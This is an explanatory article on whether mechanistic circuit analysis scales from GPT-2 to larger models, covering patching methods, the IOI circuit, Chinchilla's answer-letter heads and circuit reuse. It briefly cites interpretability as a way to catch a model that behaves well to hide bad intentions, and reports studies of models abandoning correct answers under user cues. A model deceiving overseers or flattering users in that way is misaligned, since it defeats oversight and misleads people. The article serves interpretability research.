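# Does circuit analysis scale from small models to frontier models?

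## What circuit analysis is and what "scaling" would mean

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. The researcher picks one behaviour, finds the few parts that produce it, describes what each part does, and tests that explanation by altering the network and observing what changes. The parts and the connections between them make up the circuit. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares the work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software by breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

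Researchers developed most of the method on small models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began with transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) of at most two layers, when the large model GPT-3 had 96. They hoped to find simple patterns that would carry over to bigger systems. The best-known circuit in a real language model comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, are far larger. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a safety reason for wanting to reach them: knowledge of a model's internal reasoning could help to catch one that behaves well in order to hide bad intentions. People have this worry about frontier models,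 not GPT-2 small, so the method is of little use for that purpose if it stops working somewhere between the two sizes.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as a representation of the token itself (its embedding), and every layer adds its output to it. For a model of n layers the final stream is therefore a plain sum:

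hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

Here h₀ is the embedding, and A and M are the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP blocks. Blocks affect each other only through this sum. Each block takes the sum so far as input and adds its own output to it.

The attention half consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. It compares a "query" computed at the current token with a "key" computed at each earlier token, and the better the match, the more attention that earlier token gets. The head then copies a transformed version of the earlier token's information, called the "value", to the current token. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head attends to is separate from what it copies from them, so researchers can study the two separately. In their tiny models they found induction heads, which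 continue repeated patterns. If the text has contained A followed by B and now reaches A again, an induction head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token.

The MLP half processes each token position separately, and its units are called neurons. Neurons have proved harder to interpret than heads because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed roles can arise in other ways. Sharkey and colleagues point out that heads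 can have several roles too, so a role found on one task may not hold on others.

At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The conversion to logits is linear except for a rescaling step, which analysts usually hold fixed. With that step fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions from every head and every MLP, because the residual stream is itself a sum. This makes it meaningful to ask how much one head out of thousands contributed to a particular answer.

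### Effects and patching

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the model's output itself. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes through later components that use its output. For example, if an attention head in an early layer records that a name has occurred before, and a later head uses that record to choose the answer, the early head may have a large total effect but almost no direct effect.

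To measure total effects, researchers use activation patching, which replaces a part's output on one prompt with its output on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the standard illustration. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of one MLP. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that MLP's output with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the MLP carries some information about which landmark the sentence names. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so the swap leaves those unchanged and can't reveal anything about the parts that handle them.

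Putting activations from a working prompt into a broken one shows which parts are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the opposite swap shows which parts are necessary for it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Path patching limits the replacement to one route, from a chosen part to a chosen later part. For instance, it can change only what an early head passes to the query of one late head, while everything else that uses the early head's output still receives the original. In practice this takes four runs of the model. The first two record activations on the two prompts. The third swaps the chosen head's output, freezes all other heads, and records the input the receiving part would now get. The fourth feeds in that input and lets everything after it run normally.

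### A worked example: who gets the ring?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied these tools to a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In an example from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), Matthew and Robert have fun at the school, and the text stops after "Robert gave a ring to". The next word should be "Matthew", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1.

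A simple rule for solving the task is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out something close to this rule.

The computation starts at the second "Robert", where duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "Robert" and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. An earlier head copies information about the first "Robert" to the next word, "had", and the induction heads detect the repetition by attending to "had".

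Four inhibition heads act next, at the final token, "to". They attend to the second "Robert", read the information that the name is repeated, and write a signal that reduces later heads' attention to Robert. Wang and colleagues patched in versions of this signal from altered sentences and found that it encodes both the repeated name and the position where that name first appeared, with position having the larger effect. The logit difference was approximately 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is inverted. T takes the same values for the name signal, and is 0 for a random name.

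In the last step, mover heads raise the logits of the tokens they attend to, which here are names. Because "Robert" is suppressed, they attend mostly to "Matthew" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues discovered the circuit in the reverse order, starting at the logits. They path-patched every head in turn to see which had a direct effect, and a handful of late heads stood out, including the three mover heads. To check that the mover heads really copy names, the researchers computed what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the heads that feed the movers' queries, which led them to the inhibition heads, and continued this way back to the input.

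Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces what the full model does. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about who is mentioned twice. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. That is impressive for 26 heads, but the researchers left all the MLPs running, and the model cannot do the task when they knock out every MLP after the first. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit explains the role of the heads, taking the MLPs as given.

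Faithfulness is also a weak test by itself. A circuit missing several of the 26 heads scored about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two degrade similarly. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the original 3.56. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

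One of those ways came to light when the researchers knocked out all three mover heads and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup heads, had taken over. This self-repair is a problem for the whole method, since a part can look unimportant when other parts compensate for its removal. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work that put it at about 70% of the lost effect, so removing a part still has a noticeable effect.

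The most persuasive evidence comes from testing a prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, adding a sentence about Matthew, so that his name also appears twice, should confuse it. With such sentences added, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Extra sentences about the person in Robert's role had no such effect (0.4%). Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

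### Three questions in one

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in total. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Lieberum and colleagues studied, has 80 layers of 64, or 5,120 in total. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of heads: counting only pairs of heads in different layers, GPT-2 small has 9,504 and Chinchilla has about 12.9 million. Chinchilla dates from 2022 and is far behind today's frontier models.

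*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, lists the growing number of possible combinations among the reasons to expect difficulty in models of 70 billion parameters or more. It adds two conjectures, that superposition may be worse in larger models and that responsibility for any one output may spread over many heads. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) complains that researchers have rarely tested the general assumption that larger models bring such difficulties. Venkatesh counted how many heads one must remove to do 80% of the possible damage to IOI in six models of 160 million to 7 billion parameters. The count was two to five in the first family of models and one in the second, and it did not rise steadily with size in either. Venkatesh attributes the difference to a design in which groups of heads share their keys and values, but the families also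 differ in training data and recipe, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. In the two larger models of the second family, the decisive head is also in the first layer, where removing it may damage much besides IOI, so identifying that head does not yet explain how the models perform the task.

Part of the difficulty is that "does it scale?" runs together three questions.

One question is whether the tools still work on large models. Patching might identify a few components with recognisable functions, or it might show tiny effects spread across thousands of heads. Architecture can cause problems as well as size. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. Barez and colleagues warn that a patch in one layer can change which MLPs are used in later layers. The researcher then cannot easily separate the effect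 of the patch from the effect of the rerouting.

Another is whether findings from small models hold in large ones, for example whether a bigger model that solves IOI also uses duplicate-token, inhibition and mover heads in the same arrangement. If it does, work on GPT-2 can guide the analysis of larger models. If not, each model needs its own analysis. A method can work on a larger model without settling this question. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, path patching again picked out a small set of heads with direct effects, but not all of them attended to the two names, so it was unclear whether the original finding held. Merullo and colleagues later recovered the circuit there, with some differences. Lieberum and colleagues also applied existing tools successfully to Chinchilla but had to leave open whether other models use the same algorithm.

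The last question is whether testing an explanation remains practical as models grow, which depends on how much testing one demands. Measuring direct effects takes little computation at any size, because a single run of the model gives the contributions of all parts. Ordinary patching needs a new run for each part, and path patching needs more for each route. Faster approximations estimate effects from gradients, but they can miss interactions between parts. A full completeness test was impractical even for GPT-2 small, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled and searched them instead. People must also work out what each part does, which Lieberum and colleagues call very labour-intensive. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still judged that fine-grained methods such as circuit discovery can demand more computation than is practical for frontier models.

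## Chinchilla 70B: how a large model picks the letter of the right answer

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their study of Chinchilla in July 2023. The model has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. To test circuit analysis at that size, they wanted a behaviour that smaller models lack but that a short algorithm could still describe. They chose answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

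The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 items on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gave a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. A model has to work out which option is correct and then name its letter. The study concerns the second step, which *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls symbol binding.

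### Why only the largest model could do it

The versions of Chinchilla with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters got 25%, 26% and 68% of the questions right when scored by letter, where guessing gives 25%. They got 27%, 32% and 65% when scored by the text of the answer. The 7B model therefore had a little of the knowledge but could not use it to pick the right letter. A synthetic test supports this reading. The models had to pick which of four options matched a given word fragment, which takes no factual knowledge, and again only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models divided their probability evenly among the four letters, so they had learned to reply with a letter but not how to choose one.

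Lieberum and colleagues caution that the skill may not need a large network, because the jump probably reflects how rare multiple-choice questions are in the training data, and the task may not be hard to learn. Robinson and colleagues had already found signs that size was not the only factor. They gave several models the same questions with the options in every possible order and counted how often each model chose the same answer. Two models that OpenAI had trained further from GPT-3, one on code and one to follow instructions, were far more consistent than GPT-3. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, was less consistent than GPT-3.

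### Finding the parts

Lieberum and colleagues began at the output. They ran Chinchilla on 128 prompts from six MMLU topics on which it does particularly well, and computed how much each attention head and MLP directly raised the right letter's logit compared with the average of the four letters. This isolates the choice between letters, but it leaves out the parts that make the model answer with a letter at all, several of which the researchers had noticed during their work.

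Out of 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. The researchers then patched all 45 together, using their outputs from a prompt with a different right answer. The model mostly gave that prompt's answer, and the patch recovered most of the model's normal performance.

So these parts are enough to carry the answer to the output. The test does not show that they compute the answer, because the inserted outputs already contain the results of all earlier computation in the network. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of patching finds a cross-section of a circuit and can miss what comes before and after it.

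By looking at where the 32 heads attend from the final token, the researchers sorted most of them into four loose groups:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option, whichever it is.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed label, right or wrong.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Amplification heads sit late in the network and attend to the last few tokens. The researchers guess that they strengthen a signal that is already there.

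Most of the 13 MLPs were specialised too, and contributed strongly only when one or two particular letters were correct. A head that always attends to B cannot pick the right answer by itself, but several such heads together might. Chinchilla's apparently general skill therefore depends partly on components specialised for particular letters.

### From the right text to the right letter

The correct letter heads looked most like the core of a general algorithm, and one of them, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40), had the largest direct effect of any head. It is puzzling that these heads find the right label, because the label "(C)" comes before the text of option C, so its position can't contain anything about that text. Something else must direct the heads to the right label.

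Path patching showed that the direction comes through the head's query at the final token. Heads called content gatherers attend from the final token to the end of the right option's text and copy information from there. The most important, L24 H18, has only a small direct effect, but its total effect stands out among the 45 parts because the correct letter heads depend on it.

Suppose option C is right. A content gatherer attends to the last tokens of option C's text and brings information about that option to the final token. A correct letter head uses this to form a query that matches the key at label C. It attends to that label, copies the letter's identity and raises the logit of "C". A diffuse set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, writes the letter's identity at each label regardless of which answer is right. Lieberum and colleagues describe this earlier part of the circuit as preliminary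 and did not test every connection in it.

### What does a correct letter head look for?

The information that reaches the correct letter head could encode "third item in the list" or "item labelled C". The two always coincide on ordinary questions. To tell them apart, the researchers first had to find the relevant signal.

The researchers collected each head's keys at the four labels and its query at the final token over 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and looked for the directions in which the remainders varied most. Three directions captured about 65–80% of the variation. When the researchers discarded the rest, the heads worked as well as before on questions labelled A to D. The keys formed four tight clusters, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Queries pointed towards the right letter's cluster but were more scattered, perhaps because of the model's uncertainty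 about some answers. Four points need at least three dimensions to all be equally far apart, so on this task the heads seem to use little information beyond what distinguishes the labels.

The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", and tested this by altering the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence or replacing line breaks with semicolons made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed signal recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the standard measure of prediction error. Evidently only part of the signal generalises to other labels, and the rest is specific to the letters A to D.

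The results were less informative when the options were labelled 1 to 4. Chinchilla did poorly with these labels even without any intervention, and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute. In informal checks, these heads hardly attended to the digits.

Lieberum and colleagues summarized the head in pseudocode that gets the number of the correct item, finds the label with that number, and raises the logit of its letter. They consider this only a first approximation. With unfamiliar labels, the keys and queries still point in roughly the usual directions, but they are weaker, especially when the labels are digits. The pseudocode leaves out these differences, which probably matter for predicting what the head would do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

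A cleaner description may not exist. One of the researchers pointed out, in the discussion below Lieberum and colleagues' online summary of the paper, that training would favour combining clues, such as "third in the list", "labelled C" and "two wrong answers before it". If the second option in the training data is nearly always B, nothing pushes the model to separate "second" from "B". *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) similarly proposes that when models retrieve items that a text has paired together, they can use the items' identity as well as their position.

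### Results that did not fit

Because later parts can cancel a direct effect, Lieberum and colleagues also patched each of the 45 parts separately to measure its total effect. The two measures agreed only loosely. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain. Later layers may reduce logits that are too strong, but the researchers did not investigate this.

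Total effects also varied widely from prompt to prompt. Some parts had a median effect of zero but a substantial effect on particular questions. Strangely, almost every part had a negative total effect when B was correct, so inserting its output from a prompt with answer B tended to count against B. The researchers suspected self-repair but did not establish the cause. They gave up the idea of using total effects to remove false positives from their list because the measurements were so confusing.

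The study also does not explain how Chinchilla determines the right answer to a sociology question. The researchers did not find out how the meaning of an option collects at its last token, or how a content gatherer selects the right option. They speculate that the content gatherer's query is a compressed version of the question, which matches the option that best fits the question. They also treated each MLP layer as one unit, so the study does not show what individual neurons do.

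The researchers conclude that the existing tools scale but that their own explanation is partial, with results that are "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". The evidence that the tools scale is good for the end of the circuit. The tools picked out a few dozen parts, from thousands, that together account for the answer, and path patching then led to an earlier head with an identifiable role. The evidence is weaker for individual parts, because the check meant to confirm them one by one gave uninterpretable results. The test was also favourable, since the task was simple and covered topics where the model was strong.

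The model's size may not be the cause of the messy results. Neel Nanda, a co-author, wrote in the online summary that such work is probably messy at all scales, and that researchers could study the problem faster in small models. The GPT-2 small circuit gives his view some support, since it also failed its strictest test.

### Small models can now do the task

Since 2023 much smaller models have learned to answer with a letter. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes four-option questions that state the answer in advance ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B both scored 100% on these, Llama-3.1 8B scored 92%, and GPT-2 small scored 6%. On the easier of two sets of real school science questions, Qwen scored 73% and Llama 93%, so the smaller model still falls behind when it needs knowledge.

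A model with less than a hundredth of Chinchilla 70B's parameters can therefore do what the 7B Chinchilla could not. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used a similar colour task to test versions of Olmo 7B saved at different points in training. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while the network stayed the same size. Both findings support Lieberum and colleagues' caution about the jump at 70B. They also mean that researchers no longer need a large model to study symbol binding.

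### What open models confirmed and revised

Chinchilla is not publicly available, so outside researchers have had to look for its mechanisms in other models. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They ran each model on two versions of a question with the right answer in different places, and patched the residual stream at the final token one layer at a time. In Olmo, the answer switched at layer 24 of 32 because of a single attention head in that layer. Later layers then raised the chosen letter's probability, with only one to four heads per layer contributing noticeably. As in Chinchilla, the choice of letter depended mostly on a few heads. But Olmo's MLPs raised all four letters about equally, whereas most of Chinchilla's favoured particular letters.

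When the options carried random letters such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen again favoured A, B, C and D at first, although those letters were not in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29, and Qwen at layer 23. The early preference for A to D resembles the mixture in Chinchilla's correct letter heads, but Olmo and Qwen correct for it in a late step. The newer models also did better with digits, and most of those that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested could do the colour task with letters or numbers.

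Most of this work looks at the final token, where the model must produce its answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examines earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B using probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Right after the last option, a probe could identify which position in the list held the winning answer, but the answer's letter became readable only near the point of answering. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels without moving the texts, the early probe still found the winning position but failed to predict the letter. Near the answer, the pattern reversed. The models appear to choose an option first and find its letter afterwards.

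A probe can read a signal that the model doesn't use, and the patching results here are mixed. Changing the "winner" signal just after the last option had almost no effect on the output, but changing the signal at the end of each option that marks it as right or wrong moved the relevant letter's logit 38–87% of the way to its value in the unaltered prompt. The model may therefore take its answer from the ends of the individual options, where Chinchilla's content gatherers attend, and the "winner" signal could be a by-product.

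*Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) examined 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the largest about the size of Chinchilla, and found heads that attend to the same places. These "select-and-copy" heads are in the middle layers, and their queries at the final token match the key at the line break after the right option. Removing them lowered accuracy to nearly random. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, reading the answer from a single head was up to 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own output. Unlike Chinchilla's correct letter heads, these heads do not depend on the label symbols. This difference fits the idea that choosing an option and naming it are separate steps.

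*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) found similar heads in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B while studying how misleading text changes a model's answer. In Llama, one head in layer 17 had the strongest effect. Restoring its output from a prompt without the misleading text raised the right answer's probability by 47 percentage points, and restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42. The head therefore mostly copies whichever option it attends to. Sun and colleagues found these heads more similar to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads. They also analysed how the heads choose where to attend, a question Lieberum and colleagues had left open.

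The order of steps found in Chinchilla has held up better than the details. Several model families copy information from the end of the chosen option, and at least some of them select the letter later. None of these studies shows that the second step always uses heads like L40 H62.

The number of important heads also varies between models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied cues such as "I think the answer is B" that lead models to abandon a correct answer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads to their outputs without the cue reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads. One larger model is not enough to establish a trend with size, especially since Tulchinskii and colleagues found influential single heads in far larger models.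 Gupta and colleagues also found that the same circuit played only a modest role in the model's tendency to agree with the user when it wrote answers freely, without lettered options.

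## Do the same parts do the same job in other tasks and larger models?

The IOI circuit explains how a model completes one kind of sentence. If a model used a separate circuit for every task, a full catalogue of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. To address this objection, Merullo and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the IOI circuit also exists in a larger model, and whether that model uses it for other tasks.

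### One circuit, two tasks

Their second task was Colored Objects. Each prompt starts with a solved example to show the format, then lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Small does badly at this, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads and about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

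In GPT-2 Medium, path patching on the IOI task led from mover heads back to inhibition heads, and from there to duplicate-token and induction heads, as it had in GPT-2 small. But "negative mover heads", which lower the logit of whatever they attend to, behaved differently. In GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the correct name. In GPT-2 Medium a head of this type attends only to the repeated name, so it helps the model answer correctly, and it has a larger direct effect on the answer than any other head.

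The Colored Objects circuit starts and ends in much the same way. If the question is about the pencil, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. Content gatherer heads, similar to those in Chinchilla, bring this information to the final token. Mover heads then attend to the colours and copy the one that gets the most attention. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, roughly what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at its original level of about 50%.

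The IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, or 78%. The other seven are three inhibition heads and a negative mover head used only in IOI, and three content gatherers used only in Colored Objects. Both circuits detect a repeated word and copy an answer, but the repeated word is a name to avoid in IOI and the object to look up in Colored Objects.

### Making idle heads do their job

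GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so their signal did not specifically suppress the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads do the same job in both tasks, redirecting their attention should correct the errors. When they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

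This fix is impractical because someone has to know which colours are wrong. Part of the gain is also unsurprising. The negative mover head lowers the logit of anything it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong answers was bound to help. That change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because they work mainly by redirecting the mover heads. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. As the IOI account predicts, the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer's logit. The researchers measured these changes in attention and logit contribution on the 496 prompts that the model already got right. An explanation from one task in GPT-2 small correctly predicted how particular heads in another model would respond on a different task, which is better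 evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap.

Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model fails to use its inhibition heads properly because information about which object the question names may arrive too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, which overlap with the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. A deeper model could have more inhibition heads in later layers, which might be one reason larger models do better on such tasks, but the researchers did not test this.

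### Where the overlap ends

The study's appendices report much less than 78% overlap for two more tasks in GPT-2 Medium: completing a span of years with a later year, and naming a country's capital. The circuit for years has 18 parts and shares three (17%) with IOI and four (22%) with Colored Objects. The circuit for capitals has 16 parts, of which four (25%) also belong to both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. These percentages divide by the size of one circuit, whereas the 78% divides by all the heads in either circuit. Calculated the same way as the 78%, the overlaps are only about 7–10%.

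High overlap between IOI and Colored Objects was also likely from the start. The researchers knew Colored Objects from earlier work and had noticed that it calls for a similar strategy of choosing one item from a list of candidates. They acknowledge that they could not show how far the circuit generalizes beyond the tasks they studied.

Merullo and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, comparing the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in Large and none in XL. But four of XL's ten IOI heads acted as mover heads on both tasks, and another acted as a negative mover head on both. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to reach the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads.

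The XL result shows the difference between component reuse, where one particular head serves several tasks, and functional reuse, where several tasks need the same kind of head but may each rely on different ones. Functional reuse is enough to answer the original objection, because a short list of roles could still explain many behaviours. It is less helpful for deciding which heads to monitor or edit, because researchers would have to find the relevant heads again for each task.

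### What overlap can show

Two tasks may share parts without sharing a method, because some parts may be necessary for almost everything a model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this possibility in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, IOI and school science questions. For each task, they estimated which heads and MLPs mattered most on each of 1,000 examples, and defined the task's circuit as those that were important in at least half of the examples. They then removed one task's circuit at a time and measured accuracy on every task.

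Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method of estimating importance, the difference was 5.4 points. The parts that the circuits shared were largely MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were entire MLP layers.

This does not overturn the findings in GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues compared attention heads on their two main tasks and left the MLPs running, and their circuit for a task about years shows that unrelated tasks need not share many heads. But Li and Subramani show that overlap alone is poor evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. The experiment with the inhibition heads avoids this problem because it tested what the heads do.

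Using smaller units did not solve the problem either. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks, and removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example recurred across the task's examples, compared with 89% of heads and MLPs. The heads and MLPs gave a more stable description, but it fitted every task.

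Low overlap can also mislead. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. The five ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, and only the frequency of its tokens in the training data varied. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and even repeated searches with the same kind of token found different circuits. But the circuits largely worked on one another's inputs. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

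Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on separate parts. The tests distinguished the two rules. The lack of shared heads in GPT-2 XL is therefore weak evidence that it solves IOI and Colored Objects differently.

### From smaller to larger models

Component reuse is not well defined between two models, because head 14 of layer 15 in one has no special relation to the head with the same number in the other. This holds even for models that differ only in their random starting values. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from several random starts. The heads developed at very similar points in training, but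 their positions in the network matched less well. In larger models, they appeared earlier and became stronger.

The most encouraging comparison across sizes is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which studied four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At many points in training, the researchers used a gradient-based approximation to find the smallest circuit that kept 80% of the model's performance. On IOI, models of very different sizes used the same types of head, and these types emerged after similar amounts of training. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Heads that suppress repeated words helped by lowering the wrong name's logit, as in GPT-2 Medium.

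Circuits tended to contain more parts in larger models. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much compute, even with the fast method they had chosen. Since all the models belong to one family, the study is a favourable test of whether size alone changes the algorithm.

*Position* (2025) calls on frontier developers to release small "analog" models and argues that findings from small models reliably carry over to larger ones. One of its reasons is that models' internal representations become more similar as the models grow. But two models can represent the same information and still process it through different steps.

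Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a large model's circuit from a small one's. Their method scores the importance of each head and MLP in the small model and learns a mapping from these scores to scores for the large model's parts. During training, the large model's parts with high predicted scores keep their normal activations, and the rest receive activations from an altered prompt. Training adjusts the mapping to bring the large model's output closer to normal. They measured faithfulness averaged over circuits of many sizes. A random mapping scores 0.25.

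On a multiple-choice task, the best mapping from Llama-3 1B to 3B scored 0.48, about the same as a circuit found directly in the 3B model (0.47). In the 8B model, a circuit found directly scored 1.02, while the mappings scored 0.51 from the 1B model and 0.46 from the 3B. Shao and colleagues describe this as recovering 50% and 45% of the direct result. Subtracting a random mapping's score of 0.25 from both the mapped and direct scores lowers these figures to 34% and 27%. For three pairs of Qwen-2.5 models between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, the same correction lowers the reported 28–33% to 6–14%.

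Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer gets harder as the difference in size grows. Their multiple-choice results do not clearly show this, since the 1B model predicted the 8B model's circuit slightly better than the 3B model did. The mapped scores were similar for both larger Llama models, but the direct search did much worse in the 3B model, so its score was easier to match there.

A failed mapping also does not prove that the models work differently. The method did no better than a random mapping when applied from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Medium on IOI, although Merullo and colleagues had manually found the same kinds of heads in both models. Even a successful mapping predicts only which parts matter, so researchers still have to work out what each one does.

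### Models of similar size from different families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, kept size roughly constant and varied the family. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token. Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with an average, and usually compared the damage with that from random heads in the same layers. On IOI, accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

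| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads removed | Inhibition heads removed | Mover heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | +1 | −18 |

A different type of head did the most damage in each model. Xu tested three more tasks and reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared both the main type of head and the size of its effect. Such differences are easy to find, because two effects rarely have exactly the same size. Previous-token heads were the most important type in five of the twelve.

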